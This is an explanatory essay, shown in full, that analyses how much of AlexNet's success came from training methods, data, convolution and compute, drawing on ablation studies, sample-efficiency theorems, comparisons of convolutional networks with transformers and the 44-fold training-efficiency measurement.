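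In a later forum post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy gave most of the credit for AlexNet to the engineers who had made chips faster and disks bigger, and to the tools and services used to program GPUs and to collect and label ImageNet's photographs. His experiment supports this only in part. Methods removed more mistakes than data did, whichever he changed first, and he never varied the size of the network, so he didn't measure how much a bigger computer would have helped. His argument for hardware is that after five changes he had run out of easy improvements, and he expected further large gains to need a bigger network. He also thought that several later inventions matter only in much larger networks, so an experiment at the scale of 1989 would not show their value.

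### One-change tests on ImageNet

The results for photographs differ from those for digits. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) ran dozens of tests that each changed one thing in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. To train a network in about a day on one graphics card, they shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels and halved the two large fully connected layers. Smaller images lowered the scores of three well-known networks but didn't change their ranking. The table gives some of the results as top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top guess was right.

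| Change to the baseline network | Top-1 accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| S-shaped curve (tanh) instead of ReLU | 40.1% | −7.0 |
| Batch normalisation | 49.9% | +2.8 |
| Learning rate that falls in a straight line | 49.3% | +2.2 |
| Grey images instead of colour | 41.3% | −5.8 |
| Half as many filters per layer | 41.6% | −5.5 |
| Twice as many filters per layer | 53.3% | +6.2 |
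| 400,000 training images instead of 1.2 million | 39.3% | −7.8 |

ReLUs added 7 points here, although they had made little difference to Karpathy's digit network. Their benefit seems to grow with the size of the network, though the task changed as well. It also depends on the other methods used. With batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range, ReLU's advantage over tanh shrank to 5.1 points. A network using the sigmoid, another S-shaped curve, didn't train at all without batch normalisation but reached 47.5% with it, slightly better than ReLU without it. If batch normalisation had been invented before 2012, ReLUs would look less important to AlexNet's success.

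Mishkin and colleagues found that overlapping pooling, which had helped in AlexNet's own ablation, was slightly worse in this setting than pooling without overlap, unless they padded the edges of the image. They attributed the differences mainly to the size of the pooling output, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had kept the same. Updating the weights after every image, as LeNet-5 did, gave 47.4%, about the same as the baseline, but was much slower. This supports the view that training in batches was mainly a way to use fast hardware.

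Mishkin and colleagues also combined the improvements that needed little or no extra computing, including better non-linearities, a different kind of pooling and the straight-line learning rate. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 5.9 points, to 53.0%. This was slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, which the researchers took as a sign that the improvements were nearly independent.

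That independence didn't extend to other networks. The same package raised accuracy by 4.8 points on CaffeNet with full-size images and by 3.1 on VGGNet, a deeper network, but lowered it by 1.3 on GoogLeNet, another later design. Batch normalisation also made GoogLeNet worse when the researchers added it and changed nothing else. They pointed out that its inventors had changed several other settings along with it. A strict one-change test can therefore undervalue a method that needs other adjustments to work well.

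Doubling the number of filters in every layer raised accuracy by 6.2 points, about as much as all the improved methods combined. It also roughly quadruples the arithmetic, because in most layers twice as many filters each read twice as many inputs. By this rough comparison, the improved methods helped about as much as a fourfold increase in computing, but the equivalence depends on the network's width, since doubling the width again added only 3.0 points.

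### How much the number of images matters

AlexNet had 20 times as many training images as LeNet-5, so it helps to know how a similar network performs with less data. Mishkin and colleagues trained their baseline network on random subsets of ImageNet.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.5% |
| 400,000 | 39.3% |
| 600,000 | 42.5% |
| 800,000 | 43.8% |
| 1.2 million | 47.1% |

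Doubling the training set from 200,000 to 400,000 images raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Doubling it again to 800,000 added 4.5 points, and doubling from 600,000 to 1.2 million added 4.6. The standard schedule stopped after a fixed number of training steps, so the networks with fewer images probably trained on each one more often and used about as much compute as the others. If so, the gains came from more data rather than longer training.

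With a sixth of the images, the network lost about a third of its accuracy. Mishkin and colleagues didn't test a training set as small as LeNet-5's 60,000 digits, which would presumably have lowered accuracy further. They kept the network and its settings the same throughout. A smaller network or stronger protection against overfitting might have done better with 200,000 images, so the table may overstate how much accuracy is lost by having less data.

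At the other end of the range, the networks that Krizhevsky and colleagues first trained on 15 million photographs had more than 12 times as much data as AlexNet. Their top-5 error was only 1.6 points lower, and some of that gain may have come from their extra layer. But most of the added photographs were of things outside the contest's 1,000 categories, so they were probably less useful than the same number of extra contest images.

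Correct labels mattered too. When Mishkin and colleagues gave wrong labels to 32% of the 1.2 million images, accuracy fell to 40.1%, about the same as with 400,000 correctly labelled images. A network trained on only 800,000 correctly labelled images scored 43.8%, so adding the wrongly labelled ones lowered accuracy. Counting images therefore understates the contribution of the people who checked ImageNet's labels.

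### Retraining later networks

Researchers have run similar experiments on networks designed after AlexNet. Most of these experiments start from ResNet, a 2015 family of convolutional networks with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. Because the results are for later networks, we can't use them to divide the credit for AlexNet, but they show how easily people can mistake better training for better architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers).

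In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) began with a 200-layer ResNet that had a top-1 accuracy of 79.0%. Newer training methods raised it to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%. They concluded that training methods had caused three-quarters of the improvement.

That fraction comes from adding the changes in one order, and some of them lowered accuracy when they were introduced. Increasing the training run from 90 passes to 350 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network overfitted until later changes corrected for it. Karpathy had similarly found that the 1989 network gained little from extra passes before he added augmentation. Bello and colleagues lost 0.3 points when they added dropout, then gained 1.5 points by reducing weight decay, an older method that limits overfitting by keeping weights small. In a network without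 the newer protections against overfitting, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Anyone who tested these changes separately on the original network would have rejected some of them.

The 1.5-point gain is uncertain. Bello and colleagues tested the same reduction in another experiment, with nearly the same combination of methods but different test images, and gained only 0.2 points. It isn't clear why the results differ so much.

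In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) looked for the best way to train a 50-layer ResNet without changing its architecture. They reached an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 76.1% for a widely used version of the network. Some of the gain came from more computing, because their best recipe used 600 passes through the training data instead of 90. But a shorter recipe, with 100 passes on smaller images, still reached 78.1% using a little over half the compute of the original 90-pass training. Better training methods were therefore worth at least 2 points without any extra computing.

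The best recipe helped some networks much more than others. It raised the accuracy of the 50-layer ResNet by 4.3 points but that of an 18-layer one by only 1.7, and it lowered the accuracy of several newer networks that already had well-tuned recipes. With the new recipe, ResNet-50 matched EfficientNet-B2, a 2019 design that had scored 80.1% in its original form, 4 points more than the older version of ResNet-50.

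EfficientNet-B2, the newer architecture, needed only a quarter as many operations per image as ResNet-50. But on the same chip it processed only 1,787 images per second, compared with 2,537 for ResNet-50, because it used the chip's capacity less well.

A comparison of two architectures can be unfair even when both use the same training recipe, because the recipe may suit one better. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 led by 79.9% to 79.6% when both used the recipe tuned for it, but DeiT-S led by 80.4% to 79.2% when both used the recipe tuned for DeiT-S. Repeating the ResNet training with 100 random starts gave a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so chance might explain some of the 0.3-point lead but not the 1.2-point one. A test of LeNet's architecture with AlexNet's training methods would have the same problem, because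 Krizhevsky and colleagues chose those methods to suit AlexNet.

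## How much does convolution save, and does the saving last?

Convolution reduces the number of parameters, the arithmetic per image and the number of labelled images that a network needs. The first two savings follow directly from the network's design. In AlexNet's first layer, convolution reduces parameters more than a million-fold and arithmetic 426-fold. The saving in labelled images is harder to measure. Researchers have estimated it by training networks with and without convolution and by proving theorems about simple artificial tasks. Their results suggest that convolution helps a great deal when labelled images are scarce and much less when there are billions of them.

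### AlexNet's first layer with and without convolution

AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters to a colour image. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The filters move across the image four pixels at a time and stop at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, which gives the layer 96 × 3,025 = 290,400 units. (This requires an image 227 pixels wide. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave the width as 224, which doesn't fit their other figures.)

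The table compares this layer with two alternatives that have the same number of units. In a locally connected layer, each unit still reads one small patch, but every position has its own weights. In a fully connected layer, each unit reads all 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers in the image.

| Type of first layer | Parameters, including biases | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 35 thousand | 105 million |
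| Locally connected | 106 million | 105 million |
| Fully connected | 45 billion | 45 billion |

Locality cuts the arithmetic 426-fold, because each unit takes 363 inputs instead of 154,587. As in LeNet-5, weight sharing saves no arithmetic, but it cuts the number of weights by a further factor of 3,025, the number of filter positions.

Krizhevsky and colleagues could not have trained the fully connected version. Its first layer alone would have filled 180 GB at four bytes per weight, and each of their graphics cards had 3 GB. Even with enough memory, the extra arithmetic would have lengthened their training run from five or six days to most of a year. The locally connected version would have fitted on a card, but its first layer would have had nearly twice as many parameters as the whole of AlexNet.

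These ratios compare layers with the same number of units, not networks with the same accuracy. Nobody would build a fully connected layer with 290,400 units. The convolutional layer has that many only because it applies each filter at many positions. A fully connected first layer with 4,096 units, the width AlexNet used near its output, would need about 630 million multiplications, only six times as many as the convolutional layer. The arithmetic doesn't show how accurate such a network would be.

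The saving also varies from layer to layer. In AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, the inputs are 13 by 13 positions and the filters are 3 by 3, so locality reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 19.

### Five networks and 480 digits

In 1989, LeCun tested whether these restrictions make a network more accurate. He started with 120 digits drawn with a computer mouse, 12 of each. He placed each drawing in four horizontal positions, which gave 480 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and used 320 for training and 160 for testing. All five of his networks learned the training images perfectly, so their accuracy differed only on the test images.

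| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | One, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two, locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | Two, with shared weights in one | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Two, with shared weights in both | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

Net-5 made far fewer mistakes than Net-2 with a third of the parameters, but it had 60% more connections and so did more arithmetic per image. LeCun and his colleagues cited the experiment in their paper on postal digits as evidence that a network's architecture strongly influences how well it generalises.

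The experiment probably overstates the benefit of weight sharing, though. Sharing allowed LeCun to add units without adding parameters, so Net-4 and Net-5 also had more units than Net-3. The test may have suited convolution unusually well. If LeCun divided the 480 images at random, nearly every test image was a shifted copy of a drawing in the training set, and weight sharing makes it easy to recognise a familiar pattern in a new position. The test set was also so small that the 1.5-point gap between Net-2 and Net-3 amounts to two or three images.

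Another paper of the time, *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, instead reports that a network's layout and number of connections had surprisingly little effect on generalisation, and suggests that a large and representative training sample may matter most. LeCun had only 32 training images per digit, so the two results are compatible if architecture matters mainly when data is scarce.

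### A task on which convolution provably needs fewer examples

It is hard to prove that fully connected networks need more data than convolutional ones, because a wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional one if most of its weights are zero and groups of the others are equal. A proof therefore has to show that training won't find those weights without many examples.

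Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) did this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* using a symmetry of the training process. If the same rotation scrambles every training and test image, so that each pixel value becomes a fixed mixture of all the original ones, a fully connected network will do exactly as well, on average, as before. Its first-layer units only compute weighted sums of the inputs, and for any starting weights there is an equally likely set that gives the same sums on the scrambled images. Each training step preserves this match. The argument requires starting weights drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and covers ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum and weight decay. It doesn't apply to convolutional networks, because the scrambling mixes distant pixels and destroys the local patches that the filters operate on.

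A small example in the paper shows why this symmetry makes a network need more training examples. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is either +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Because of the symmetry, the network's answer to a new input can depend only on how much the input overlaps with each training example. If the non-zero number is in a position where no training example had one, the overlap is zero whatever the sign, so the network does no better than chance. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the positions are new, and the network is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A network that used the same weight at every position could learn the rule from a single example.

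The main theorem uses a harder task. Each input consists of 2d random numbers from a normal distribution, and the label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares:

label = sign of (x₁² + … + x_d²) − (x_{d+1}² + … + x_{2d}²)

A training method with this symmetry must be able to learn every rotated version of the task as well as the original. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 separate quantities, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to d². For a small two-layer convolutional network, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on d, because the network's design already adds up the values in each half and leaves only a few weights to learn.

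On this task, convolution saves more training examples as images get larger. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of inputs, which raises the minimum number of examples a fully connected network needs 16-fold, while the convolutional network needs no more than before. AlexNet's images had about 150 times as many inputs as LeNet-5's, which would raise the fully connected network's minimum about 23,000-fold.

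That figure shouldn't be applied to photographs, because the theorem's inputs are pure noise and comparing the sums of squares of two halves has little in common with recognising a dog. Li and colleagues also tried real photographs from CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks again did better, but the networks only had to tell whether one colour channel was stronger than another, not recognise the objects.

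The result also depends on the training method. Adam, a close relative of the AdamW algorithm that Karpathy used, lacks the full symmetry. For methods like Adam, Li and colleagues proved only that the number of examples must grow in proportion to d, using a task in which the network must tell whether two white pixels are adjacent or one pixel apart. The theorem also doesn't cover data augmentation, because shifting or mirroring an image depends on how its pixels are arranged. A fully connected network trained on shifted or mirrored copies receives some of the information that convolution builds in.

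### Separating locality from weight sharing

The theorem compares fully connected networks with convolutional ones, so it doesn't separate the effects of locality and weight sharing. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates them using a task somewhat more like looking for an object in a photograph. Each image consists of k patches of d numbers, with random noise throughout. One randomly chosen patch also contains a fixed pattern, with its sign either unchanged or reversed, and the network has to classify the image by that sign.

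Their results, without constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of the noise level, are as follows.

| Network | Training examples | With k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least k²d | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | At least kd; k(k + d) is enough | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | k + d is enough | 200 |

The fully connected network needs k times as many examples to find out where the patches are, and k times as many again because it learns the pattern separately for each patch. It also needs d times as many because the pattern consists of d numbers. Locality removes the cost of finding the patches, and weight sharing removes the cost of relearning the pattern in each one. (One theorem in the paper's main text prints k²d as the minimum for the locally connected network, but its proof and the abstract give kd.)

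In the example with 100 patches, locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of training examples needed at least 50-fold. Weight sharing therefore matters as much as locality here, although it saved no arithmetic in AlexNet's first layer. Both savings would be much smaller if the pattern consisted of only a few numbers or the image of only a few patches.

Real photographs are more complicated than this model because they contain several objects, which vary in shape and size and overlap the boundaries between patches. The networks in the proofs also have just one hidden layer. Lahoti and colleagues left deeper networks and images with several patterns to future work.

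### Removing the restrictions from working networks

Experiments on photographs give a different ranking. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) built a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with only one. Both networks end with two fully connected layers. He then made a locally connected version of each network by removing weight sharing, and a fully connected version by removing locality too. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs.

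| Network | Parameters | After 400 passes | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 million | 88.84% | 89.79% |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.13% | 86.07% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 million | 64.78% | 63.62% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 million | 84.14% | 87.05% |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 million | 81.52% | 85.86% |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 million | 72.77% | 78.63% |

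After 4,000 passes, locality added 22 points in the deep network and 7 in the shallow one. Weight sharing added only about 4 points in the deep network and 1 in the shallow one. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, the shallow network did slightly better without weight sharing (94.0% against 93.4%).

In LeCun's experiment, by contrast, locality had added 1.5 points and weight sharing almost 10. The amount of data may explain much of the reversal. Weight sharing mainly reduces the number of training examples a network needs, and Neyshabur had over 150 times as many training images as LeCun, along with strong data augmentation. But the tasks and networks also differed. Neither experiment tried weight sharing without locality, so both measured only what weight sharing adds to a network that already has locality.

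Longer training partly made up for the lack of convolution, but only in the shallow network. Ten times as many passes over the training data raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy by almost 6 points and narrowed its gap with the convolutional version from 11.4 points to 8.4. In the deep network, the gap widened from 24 points to 26.

Neyshabur also looked for a training method that would produce local connections without building them in. His algorithm, β-lasso, continually pushes weights towards zero and removes those that become very small. With it, the shallow fully connected network reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, up from 78.6% and within 2 points of the convolutional version. Most of the surviving weights in its first layer were in small patches, much as in a locally connected network.

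The convolutional network that Hinton's group trained with dropout in 2012 reached 84.4% accuracy on the same task. A fully connected network could match the convolutional networks of AlexNet's time on small photographs, but only with a much later training method, 256 million parameters and 4,000 passes. The altered training images also gave it some information about how photographs are laid out, so it didn't learn locality entirely on its own.

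d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, investigated when during training the restrictions matter. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and saved copies of it along the way. They converted each copy into a fully connected network that computed exactly the same outputs, with zeros for all the missing connections, and then continued training with every weight free to change.

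The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, and an ordinary fully connected network reached 55% to 57.5%. A network converted before any training still reached about 62.5%, so starting from the pattern of a convolutional network was useful in itself. When d'Ascoli and colleagues converted the network after about 20 passes, it did slightly better than the convolutional one. Its longer training at a lower learning rate probably doesn't explain the gain, because networks converted at the end of the convolutional run received the same extra training and didn't improve.

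The converted networks stayed close to their starting points. The weights outside the original patches never accounted for more than 8% of the total weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. A fully connected network can therefore represent good solutions, but ordinary training from random weights doesn't reach them with this amount of data.

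### How much data and computing replace convolution?

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested whether enough data could make up for the missing restrictions. Their fully connected networks (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) had modern features such as shortcut connections, but none designed specifically for images. They shrank the photographs for these networks to at most 64 by 64 pixels. They trained some MLPs only on the task's own images. They pre-trained others on about 12 million photographs from the larger ImageNet collection, then trained them further on the task itself (fine-tuning). For comparison, they trained an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet-18) from scratch at the original image sizes.

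| Task | Fully connected, no pre-training | Fully connected, pre-trained | ResNet-18, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 31.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 31.7% | 43.3% | 69.7% |

With pre-training, the fully connected network beat ResNet-18 on the three tasks with small images. ResNet-18 had no pre-training, though, and would presumably have improved with it too. On ImageNet, the pre-trained network was still 26 points behind.

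Bachmann and colleagues raised the ImageNet score to 51.5% by averaging the network's predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. The 58% reported in the paper's abstract uses more lenient labels, which accept any of the objects in a picture. The 8-point gain from cropping suggests the network had trouble with objects away from the centre. AlexNet, whose filters work the same way at every position, gained only 1.5 points from averaging over ten crops.

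The cost of the pre-training can be compared with AlexNet's. The largest network had 124 million parameters and made 800 passes through 12 million images. A fully connected network uses each weight once per image, so the formula from the LeNet-5 calculation gives:

124 million × 2 × 3 × 12 million × 800 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 15 times AlexNet's training compute, with ten times as many labelled images and a decade of better training methods. The result was still worse than that of a single AlexNet, which classified 62.5% of the 2010 contest's test images correctly. The comparison is rough, because the test images differ and AlexNet's input images were larger. But it strongly suggests that the Toronto group could not have won in 2012 by training a fully connected network on the same hardware.

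Data augmentation partly substituted for convolution. A network trained only on CIFAR-10, with augmentation, scored 75.4% on that dataset, while one pre-trained on 12 million photographs without augmentation scored 69.9%. Bachmann and colleagues suggested that augmentation indirectly supplies an inductive bias, and they found that it also made the learned filters more local.

They also estimated how best to divide a growing compute budget between a larger network and more images. With ten times as much compute, a fully connected network should have about 2.2 times as many parameters and train on about 4.5 times as many images. For transformers that process text, parameters and training data should each grow by a factor of roughly 3.2. A network without convolution's assumptions should therefore use extra compute mainly to train on more data, so faster chips alone would not have replaced convolution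 in 2012.

### Transformers and convolutional networks at large scale

The vision transformer is a less extreme alternative. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into patches and processed them as a transformer processes the words of a sentence. They reported that, after pre-training on large amounts of data, their networks performed very well compared with the best convolutional ones and took substantially less computing to train. Many researchers took this as a sign that built-in assumptions hinder a network once data is plentiful.

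However, a vision transformer keeps some of convolution's assumptions. It applies the same weights to every patch, and it keeps a coarse form of locality because each patch is made of neighbouring pixels. The success of transformers therefore shows that a network doesn't need convolution in every layer, but not that it can do without assumptions about images. With little data, making weaker assumptions than a convolutional network can be a disadvantage, as Karpathy found with his tiny transformer.

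Early comparisons also tended to combine a new architecture with new training methods. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) tried to separate their effects by changing a standard convolutional network step by step towards the design of a transformer, while keeping it purely convolutional. The resulting networks, called ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers in accuracy and scaling, so at least part of the transformers' lead had come from training procedures and design choices other than attention.

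Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with far more data in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pre-trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They compared the results with published scores for transformers pre-trained on a 3-billion-image version of the same collection. The computing column gives pre-training time on TPU-v4 chips, which Google designs for neural networks.

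| Network | Type | Pre-training, in core hours | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Extra augmentation during fine-tuning raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%, compared with 86.8% for the best NFNet without the additional data. Smith and colleagues concluded that data and compute matter most for any sensibly designed network, and found no strong evidence that transformers do better in a fair comparison.

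The evidence for equality is good but not exact. The core hours are estimates, and they measure time on one type of chip, not operations. Smith and colleagues had optimised the NFNets for TPU-v4 and acknowledged that these networks ran less well on other hardware. The convolutional networks were also trained on a somewhat larger collection of images. Every network scored about 90%, so the test may be too easy to reveal a difference between them.

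Combining the two designs may work better than either alone. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes networks that use both convolution and the transformer's exchange of information between patches. Trained only on ImageNet's own images, one reached 85.1%, while DeiT-B, a pure transformer, reached 83.1% with twice as much arithmetic per image. After pre-training on 3 billion images, the largest hybrid reached 90.88%, 0.4 points above ViT-G/14. The smaller lead is consistent with convolution mattering less as data grows, but these networks also differ in other ways, and improvements are harder near 90%.

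### What this means for LeNet and AlexNet

LeNet-5 and AlexNet both use convolution, but locality and weight sharing save more in a larger network. Each unit in LeNet-5's first layer reads 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so locality cuts that layer's arithmetic 41-fold. In AlexNet's first layer, locality cuts the arithmetic 426-fold. Weight sharing cuts the number of first-layer weights 784-fold in LeNet-5 and 3,025-fold in AlexNet.

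The practical consequences differed even more. With a fully connected first layer of the same size, LeNet-5 would have taken about a month to train instead of two to three days, which was slow but possible in 1998. The same change would have made AlexNet impractical to train.

Multiplying the 190,000-fold growth in training compute by 426 or by the tenfold increase in the saving would still be wrong. The 190,000 figure compares the operations the two convolutional networks performed, so it already reflects what locality saved in each.

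It is less certain whether the gain in accuracy also grew with scale. The theorem by Li and colleagues implies that it should grow on their artificial task. In the tests by Bachmann and colleagues, the accuracy gap between ResNet-18 and a fully connected network without pre-training was 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 38 on ImageNet. But the fully connected network made 3.6 times as many mistakes as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and only 2.3 times as many on ImageNet. The two datasets also differ in the number of categories and training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

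Convolution distinguished AlexNet from the contest's runner-up less than it may seem. The runner-up used Fisher vectors, which treated patches from different parts of the image in much the same way, so its designers had built in similar assumptions by hand.

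## How was the 44-fold gain in training efficiency measured?

By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer arithmetic operations than AlexNet needed. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured this gain by comparing how much training AlexNet and 15 later networks needed to reach the same accuracy. Reasonable changes to their method would give 30 or 60 instead of 44, and running time on the graphics chips of the period fell by much less.

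### One threshold for sixteen networks

Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level reached by a widely used copy of AlexNet in PyTorch, a free software library for training networks. In 2012, a single original AlexNet scored 81.8% on the contest's validation images. About half of the difference arises because Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, while Hernandez and Brown used only the central crop.

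They took most of the later networks from public code and trained them with the suggested settings. For EfficientNet-b0, which turned out to be the most efficient, they relied on figures from its designers. They recorded how many passes through the training images each network needed to reach the threshold, then calculated its training compute:

training compute = passes × images per pass × operations per image × 3

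The factor of three covers the backward pass, as in the LeNet-5 calculation. (The formula printed in the paper omits it, but the totals include it.) For AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, the calculation gives:

AlexNet: 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion × 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷

EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 1.28 million × 0.39 billion × 3 ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁵

Dividing the first total by the second gives 44. AlexNet's total is a little over half of the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, mainly because Hernandez and Brown counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation instead of two. They counted every network this way, so the difference doesn't affect the ratio.

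### Fewer passes and less arithmetic per image

The number of images per pass is the same for every network, so the gain is the reduction in passes multiplied by the reduction in arithmetic per image. The table shows both reductions for each network that held the efficiency record. The dates are from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of records.

| Network | Date | Passes | Billion operations per image | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from less arithmetic per image | Total gain |
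|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, so its second factor is below 1. It was more efficient overall because it reached the threshold in 8 passes instead of 90. The ShuffleNets cut the arithmetic per image 5.5-fold but needed more passes than GoogLeNet. EfficientNet-b0 used almost three times as much arithmetic per image as ShuffleNet v2 but needed a fifth of the passes.

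Every network trained on the same photographs, and EfficientNet-b0 needed fewer passes through them to reach the threshold. Hernandez and Brown describe this reduction as a gain in data efficiency, but the experiment doesn't show that EfficientNet-b0 could have reached the threshold with a smaller set of photographs.

The 44-fold gain also describes the most efficient network available in 2019. The median gain over AlexNet among all 15 later networks in Hernandez and Brown's appendix is only 3.6-fold. Two of them, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy. ResNet-50 needed less than half as much as AlexNet, but the ShuffleNets were about ten times as efficient as ResNet-50 at this threshold. Researchers had designed the larger networks to reach much higher accuracy, which a threshold of 79.1% doesn't measure.

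### Which ideas produced the gain?

Hernandez and Brown tentatively credited the gain to five ideas. They ran a few ablations and otherwise relied on what each network's designers had said, though they noted that designers have an incentive to emphasise what is new in their work.

- **Batch normalisation** had earlier reduced the operations needed to match Inception, a version of GoogLeNet, 14-fold. Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, and the network learned nothing.
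- **Residual connections**, the shortcuts introduced with ResNet, are part of both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown didn't estimate their effect separately.
- **Sparsity** means leaving out many of the connections between units. They suggested that it was worth at least 4.3-fold, GoogLeNet's whole gain, because GoogLeNet's designers had named it as their main inspiration.
- **Scaling** means choosing a network's depth, width and image size to suit the target. Shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit the AlexNet threshold made it 2.1 times as efficient.
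- **Architecture search** uses a program to look for good designs. They linked it to EfficientNet-b0's 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet v2.

These estimates can't all be independent factors. Multiplying the four that have numbers gives about 230, five times the measured gain, even with residual connections left out. Hernandez and Brown warned that efficiency gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. For example, a ShuffleNet that learns nothing without batch normalisation can't be used to put a number on batch normalisation's contribution. The 14-fold gain for batch normalisation also comes from a test with a different network and a higher threshold.

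The estimate for sparsity is especially doubtful. GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per image than AlexNet, so its 4.3-fold gain came entirely from needing fewer passes over the training data. Sparse connections may have helped indirectly by making a deeper network practical to train, but GoogLeNet also differed from AlexNet in many other ways.

Hernandez and Brown also counted only the final training run, so the 44-fold figure excludes the compute used to train trial networks while searching for a good architecture. On the other hand, it excludes the compute saved by methods that reduce the number of trial runs, such as those that let a network train well under a wider range of settings.

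### How the measurement choices affect the result

AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, so the last 28 added only 0.3 points. If Krizhevsky and colleagues had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30-fold instead of 44-fold. They counted AlexNet's training until it had almost stopped improving, but counted the later networks' training only until they passed the threshold, when most were still improving quickly.

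The learning-rate schedule had an even larger effect. The original AlexNet schedule divides the learning rate by ten every 30 passes, and accuracy jumps after each drop. When Hernandez and Brown tried similar schedules on the later networks, many crossed the threshold at pass 31. They therefore switched those networks to a learning rate that falls smoothly. This often multiplied the measured efficiency by two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

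They kept AlexNet's original training schedule. That is defensible if the aim is to compare the training methods of 2012 with those of 2019, since a better schedule is also algorithmic progress. But it means the 44-fold gain doesn't come from network design alone. AlexNet reached 78.8% two passes through the training data after its second drop in learning rate, so it too might have got there sooner with a different schedule.

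The 44-fold gain is sensitive to the number of training passes because EfficientNet-b0 needed only four. With three passes the gain would have been 59-fold, and with five it would have been 35-fold. The run also used one pass of warm-up, a period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually, instead of the usual five. With five passes of warm-up, the model probably couldn't have reached the threshold in four passes.

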